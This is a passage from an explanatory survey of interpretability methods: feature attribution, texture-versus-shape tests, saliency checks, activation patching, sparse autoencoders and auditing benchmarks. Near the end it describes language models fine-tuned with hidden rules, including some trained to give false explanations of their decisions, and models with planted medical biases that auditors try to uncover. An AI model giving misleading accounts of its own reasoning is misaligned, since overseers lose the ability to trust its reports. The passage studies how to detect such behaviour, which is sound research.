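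Their evidence on how often the problem arises is more mixed. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, whereas Bensmail found that boosted trees gave nearly identical explanations when only the random seed changed. Different settings for random sampling may explain much of the difference. Their formula for the size of the effect also fits poorly. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that boosted trees will use the favoured one 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for depth-3 trees.

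They propose giving up completeness by training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and reporting a tie where the average doesn't separate two features. Their sample code changes only XGBoost's seed and keeps the other default settings, so it would probably train the same model 25 times. Users would have to turn on random sampling to get models that differ. In the four-bit example, averaging over A and B gives a tie between x1 and x2. The tie is a fair summary of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is wrong as a description of A and contains less information than model class reliance, which reports the whole range.

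### Texture or shape

The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about what a classifier relies on. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. They used software that redraws one image in the style of another to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People usually labeled such a picture "cat", while the networks usually labeled it "elephant". In response, many researchers looked for ways to make networks rely more on shape.

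Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the design of that experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures also included colour and small pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so they took up far more of the picture than the shape did. Participants answered by clicking icons showing the objects' silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

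Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose from a list of category names. No one saw the same photograph in two versions. The networks classified the same pictures.

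The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
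| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images, but only 28 percent when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy without local shape, so the weakness isn't built into convolutional networks. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people on every cue except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

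The comparison between cues is not fully reliable, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the texture filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18 percent of the shape. This must account for some of the difference between 80 and 28 percent. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same pictures. The standard ResNet-50 depended more than people did on every cue tested, including texture. With the texture filter, it lost about 20 percent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 percent.

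The objection about impossible inputs applies here too. A shuffled photograph contains straight edges between the pieces that no real photograph has, and a network may fail because of those edges rather than the missing shape. Modern training recipes often include artificially damaged images, which may have prepared some networks for this kind of alteration. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 recognized them with high confidence, so they may not be typical.

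Both experiments could be right about the same network. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2t + s, where texture t and shape s are each −1 or +1 and always agree in ordinary photographs. When the two conflict, the classifier always follows texture. If an experimenter removes texture by setting t to 0, accuracy stays at 100 percent because shape alone gives the right answer. The conflict test shows which cue has more influence on the output, while the removal test shows whether the classifier stays accurate without that cue. Permutation importance belongs with the conflict tests, because shuffling can replace a feature's value with a misleading one instead of a neutral one. Shuffling t would lower this classifier's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

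Burgert and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of image. Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was removed than those trained on everyday photographs, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. All the networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come largely from the training data.

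## Gradients, internal activations and tests with planted rules

Anyone who can run a classifier can change its inputs. Someone with access to its weights can also calculate in one pass how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, and can read or overwrite the network's internal values. Researchers can test whether this access helps people predict what a classifier will do by planting rules in models during training, so that they know the right explanation.

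### Saliency maps and randomization checks

The gradient of a classifier's score consists of the score's slope with respect to each input feature. For the linear score w1x1 + w2x2, the gradient is (w1, w2) at every input. A network's gradient varies from one input to the next, but a single backward pass computes all the slopes at a given input, even for an image with 100,000 pixels. A saliency map shows the size of the slope at each pixel.

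The slope can understate an input's importance where the score has levelled off. Suppose a score equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the score to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplying by the distance. From a baseline of 0, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the full difference in the score.

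Other variants alter the gradient as it passes back through the network to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values at each layer. The resulting maps often look convincing because they outline the object in a photograph, but a simple edge detector also outlines the object without using the classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The parameter randomization test replaces trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively until none of the originals remain, and compares the maps before and after. The data randomization test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution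 in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps didn't depend on the weights or the training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the parameter randomization test with eight methods, and the maps changed for all those that leave the gradient unmodified.

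These tests can only rule out a method, because even a procedure that generated random noise using the weights as a seed would pass both.

### The average gradient outer product

A saliency map describes one input, and averaging gradients over many inputs can hide a strong effect because positive and negative slopes cancel. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) averages products of slopes instead:

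M = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the score at example i. Each diagonal entry of M is the mean squared slope for one feature. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the input directions in which the score changes most, and a direction with an eigenvalue of zero has no slope at any of the examples.

For two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, compare two scores:

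| Score | Average gradient | Diagonal of M | Off-diagonal entry | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 − x2)² | (0, 0) | 8, 8 | −8 | 16 and 0 |
| x1² + x2² | (0, 0) | 4, 4 | 0 | 4 and 4 |

Neither feature appears to matter in the average gradients, and both appear to matter equally in the diagonals. Only the whole matrix shows that the first score depends on one direction, the difference between the features, while the second depends on two.

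*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) connected this matrix to what neural networks learn. On a variety of classification tasks, the AGOP of a trained network had a correlation above 0.97 with a matrix computed from its first-layer weights, which shows the input directions that layer amplifies. A kernel machine has no such layer, but it does have an AGOP, which the paper uses to build a recursive feature machine. This algorithm alternates between reweighting the features by the AGOP and refitting the prediction function (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024, *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*). With the score (x1 − x2)², an accurate AGOP would make the kernel treat any two inputs with the same value of x1 − x2 as identical.

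Learned weights of this kind don't always find the right features. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, studied kernel ridge regression with one adjustable weight per feature. They examined stationary points, which are settings of the weights where gradient descent would stop. Under some conditions, a Laplacian kernel gives weight to every feature that has an effect of its own, while a Gaussian kernel can miss effects that aren't linear. Both can miss a feature that acts only through interactions if the features it interacts with have no weight yet. Classifier C from the four-bit example is such a case when all sixteen inputs are equally likely. Both kernels can approximate practically any function, so capacity doesn't explain why the Gaussian kernel misses effects that the Laplacian kernel finds.

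Gradients do distinguish A, B and C on the four inputs that occur. If bits are written as −1 and +1 and each classifier as a product, the diagonal of the AGOP is (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for B and (1, 0, 1, 1) for C. A gradient describes how the output would change just beside a familiar input, so it depends on the classifier's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, much as shuffling does.

But a small change can have a different effect from a flip. Moving x3 and x4 slightly in the same direction changes C's score twice as fast as moving either alone, yet flipping both leaves it unchanged. The answers on the sixteen inputs don't determine the slopes. For the support vector machine from the four-bit example, the slope for x1 at the familiar inputs is 0.71 when calculated from the kernel. Rewriting the score as a sum of products of bits gives the same score for all sixteen inputs, but a slope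 of 0.50. Language models have the same problem, because their inputs are separate words and the gradient measures the effect of moving towards points between them.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested whether the AGOP can improve explanations of individual predictions. The method multiplies the gradient by the AGOP, without its weakest directions, and then by each feature's distance from its average. Katakam trained networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the label. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the formula that generated the labels, followed by the percentage of credit that went to irrelevant features. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input.

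| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |

As in the simulations by Hooker and Mentch, the right answer here is the formula used to generate the data, which the networks may not have followed. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on noisy training labels but only about 84 or 85 percent on test data for the two harder tasks, so they probably used irrelevant features to memorize the noise. AGOP-IxG may hide this reliance because it averages over the training set, in which case its scores would match the formula better than they match the model. On two real datasets, Katakam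 removed the features each method ranked highest and retrained the network. All five methods were nearly tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

### From presence to use

A gradient measures how the output changes with the input, but it doesn't show what the network computes in between. Probes can be used to examine the intermediate activations, but even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a network copies all four input bits into a hidden layer and then outputs its copy of x1. A linear probe can recover x3 perfectly from that layer, although x3 has no effect on the output.

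Activation patching tests use by intervening. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on a "clean" input and store its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" input that differs in a chosen way.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean result.

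The effect is this movement divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, and it usually lies between 0 and 1. In the four-bit network, suppose the clean input is 1111 and the corrupted one is 0011. Restoring the copy of x1 changes the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1, while restoring the copy of x2 has no effect. The test therefore identifies the network as A, not B, using only inputs that occur in the data. But the patched network holds a 1 for x1 and a 0 for x2, a combination that no familiar input produces, so the objection to shuffled features applies to activations too.

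The result also depends on the direction of the replacement. If a network outputs 1 when either copy is 1, restoring one copy in the corrupted run restores the output, but removing one copy from the clean run does nothing because the other copy is still 1. If the network requires both copies to be 1, restoring one does nothing and removing one changes the output. An analyst who tries only one direction could conclude that both copies matter or that neither does.

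*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) says that activation patching can replace an activation with one from another input, an average over many inputs, zero, or the activation produced when noise is added to the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption and output measure could lead to very different conclusions about which components matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching allows definitive causal claims, but each claim applies only to the inputs, replacement and output measure used.

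Patching also takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Researchers can then confirm the most promising results with exact patching. Relevance patching, or RelP, modifies the backward pass to get better estimates.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

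Patching requires choosing what to replace, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers, or more often a language model, then label each pattern from the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that by mid-2024 researchers were using these autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. It also discusses their failures, including patterns that never activate, duplicate each other, or change with the random seed. Like a successful probe, an active pattern may reflect information that the network doesn't use for the decision being studied.

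Researchers use circuit tracing to study how the patterns affect one another. They replace some of the network's layers with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what those layers compute. They then draw a graph whose weighted arrows run from the input through the active patterns to the output. The graph describes the modified network, so they still have to check it by intervening on the original.

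### Hidden decision trees in 720 language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods help predict a model's decisions. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to give yes/no answers according to hidden decision trees. Each input described a car, a film or a request to an AI system using ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. The trees reached an answer after one to four questions. The researchers kept only models that gave the same answer as their tree on more than 95 percent of validation inputs.

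Often the simplest way to learn a language model's rule is to ask the model. If that works, a method that inspects activations may get credit for information that was available without it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained three groups of models: one to explain the true rule, one only to answer, and one to explain a false rule based on entirely different fields. A model in the last group might reject a car because of its mileage but give its colour as the reason.

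For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one method for those inputs. It wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that this procedure predicted correctly. The last column, for models trained without explanations, gives an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for naming the right fields. "Token similarity" lists the words closest to the model's activations, and the logit lens shows the next word the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

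| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading | Fields named (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
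| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Asking worked best when the explanations were faithful, but reduced accuracy when they were misleading. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Each average has a 90 percent margin of error of about 2 points, but all the methods were tested on the same models and examples, so comparisons between them are probably more precise.

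Zhong and colleagues also ran a program that had no access to the model's internals. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a majority vote. Its accuracy was 77.1 percent without explanations and 78.5 percent with misleading ones, about as good as the gradient-based methods. Its design took advantage of the fact that the rule was a shallow tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, the program's success suggests that GPT-5.1 didn't extract everything the examples contained, and gradients may have helped partly by making up for that.

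Gradients helped more with finding the fields than with predicting the answers. For trees with four questions, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming fields by 22.7 points, but raised prediction accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. Such a tree has 15 places to split, and ten examples reveal little about where the numerical thresholds lie. With only three examples, prediction was on average about ten points better with the extra information than without it.

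A coding agent tried 78 versions of the procedure over about 25 hours, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

### What the methods respond to

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each method gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in these scores was explained by which field was being scored, how much more by the field's current value, and how much more by whether the hidden rule used the field. The table gives these amounts as percentages.

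| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Autoencoder, most active patterns | 10.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Autoencoder, patterns chosen by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself, regardless of the rule. The autoencoders had a similar problem. A pattern for the BMW brand became active whenever the text described a BMW, even if the brand had nothing to do with the model's decision. Zhong and colleagues call this the difference between representing the task and computing the decision, which is the same as the distinction between presence and use.

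Their analysis is less conclusive about autoencoders than about the logit lens. They scored each field by the activity of patterns whose written descriptions mentioned it, but the descriptions of the patterns chosen by gradient hardly ever mentioned any of the fields. The analysis could therefore have missed useful patterns that were poorly described. It also left out circuit tracing. The circuit-tracing graphs were so large that the researchers filtered them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 read them, so the method could have failed because of the graphs, the cuts or GPT-5.1.

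GPT-5.1 also could not choose its own examples in the experiment. Someone who can run a model freely can change one field at a time. Zhong and colleagues did this to find the correct fields for scoring. They drew 10,000 new values for each field while holding the others fixed, and counted the field if the answer changed more than 1 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore measures what internal access adds when queries are scarce.

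Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that shallow trees in a 2-billion-parameter model are far simpler than most behaviour an auditor would care about. They argue that methods that fail in this favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is plausible if the setting is favourable in every respect, but fine-tuning may have damaged the models in ways that made some methods look worse.

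### Deep trees with simple rules

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined that possibility. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular behaviour so that they can study it. The original fine-tuning of 80 Pando car models had reduced their scores on a conversation test to 86 percent of the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, which preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the lens's poor result in Pando may be partly due to the training method.

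They also found that a tree's depth, the number of questions on the path to a label, can greatly overstate the difficulty of its rule. The labels at the ends of the branches were random, so both answers to a question could lead to the same result. In one tree of depth three, only whether the car was used affected the result, although Zhong and colleagues had stated that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth.

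Trees of depth two include both the easiest and the hardest rules possible with two yes/no questions. If each of the four endpoints covers a quarter of the inputs, two must be yes and two must be no to meet the requirement for roughly equal numbers of each answer. There are six ways to arrange them. In two, the first question alone decides the answer. In another two, the second question alone decides it, provided that both branches split the second field at the same point. The remaining two are XOR, where neither field predicts the answer on its own.

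Wang and colleagues measured this "effective complexity" with a proxy, best 1-field accuracy. For each hidden rule, they tried every rule based on a single field and recorded the highest accuracy on the experiment's 100 inputs. A high value means the hidden rule is nearly as simple as a one-field rule.

| Depth | Mean best 1-field accuracy (%) | Rules matched exactly by one field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 20 of 20 |
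| 2 | 82.8 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5 | 0 of 20 |

Depth, like capacity, describes the family from which the experimenters drew a rule, while best 1-field accuracy describes the function they got. This accuracy is a crude proxy for a rule's complexity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because one field can approximate two rules equally well even if one is much more complicated. It also doesn't measure how two or more fields combine.

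Even so, the proxy explained a correlation among the original 80 models. After allowing for tree depth, models with better general knowledge and conversation scores had rules that were easier to recover, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for the procedures that used a language model. The same correlation appeared when GPT-5.1 received only the ten examples and no information from the model's internals. Those examples agreed with the hidden rule, so the model's general knowledge could not have affected how easy they were to interpret. The correlation therefore does not show that interpretability methods work better on more capable models.

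Simple rules were both easier to recover and less damaging to train into a model. Within each depth, best 1-field accuracy correlated with success at recovering the rule (0.46 to 0.78) and with the two measures of general ability (0.36 and 0.34). When Wang and colleagues controlled for best 1-field accuracy, the correlations between ability and recovery fell towards zero, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rule simplicity doesn't confound the retraining result, because each comparison used the same rule before and after.

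### A test on a larger model

Wang and colleagues also trained biases into Llama 3.1 8B, a model with four times as many parameters. Different versions learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. A language model acting as an auditor saw ten of the biased model's answers, could ask that model more questions, and then described any bias it found. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The study covered 163 versions whose bias was strong enough.

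The auditor did best on race and worst on age. This matched how often the models' step-by-step reasoning used the feature behind a biased answer (79 percent of the time for race, 44 percent for sex and 9 percent for age). As in Pando, asking the model worked when its explanation was informative.

The results for internal methods agreed less well with Pando. The auditor did better on race with sparse autoencoders, with the Jacobian lens, which uses average slopes to translate activations into words, and with steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations. But steering lowered the average grade on age by 0.21. In one case, a steered reply included a made-up lithium prescription, and the auditor pursued a theory about bipolar disorder without testing the patient's age.

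This study differs from Pando in task, auditor, fine-tuning method and model size, so it can't show that size explains the different results. It also didn't test the gradient-based attribution methods that did best in Pando. The bias on which all three internal methods helped was the one the models' own reasoning already revealed most often.
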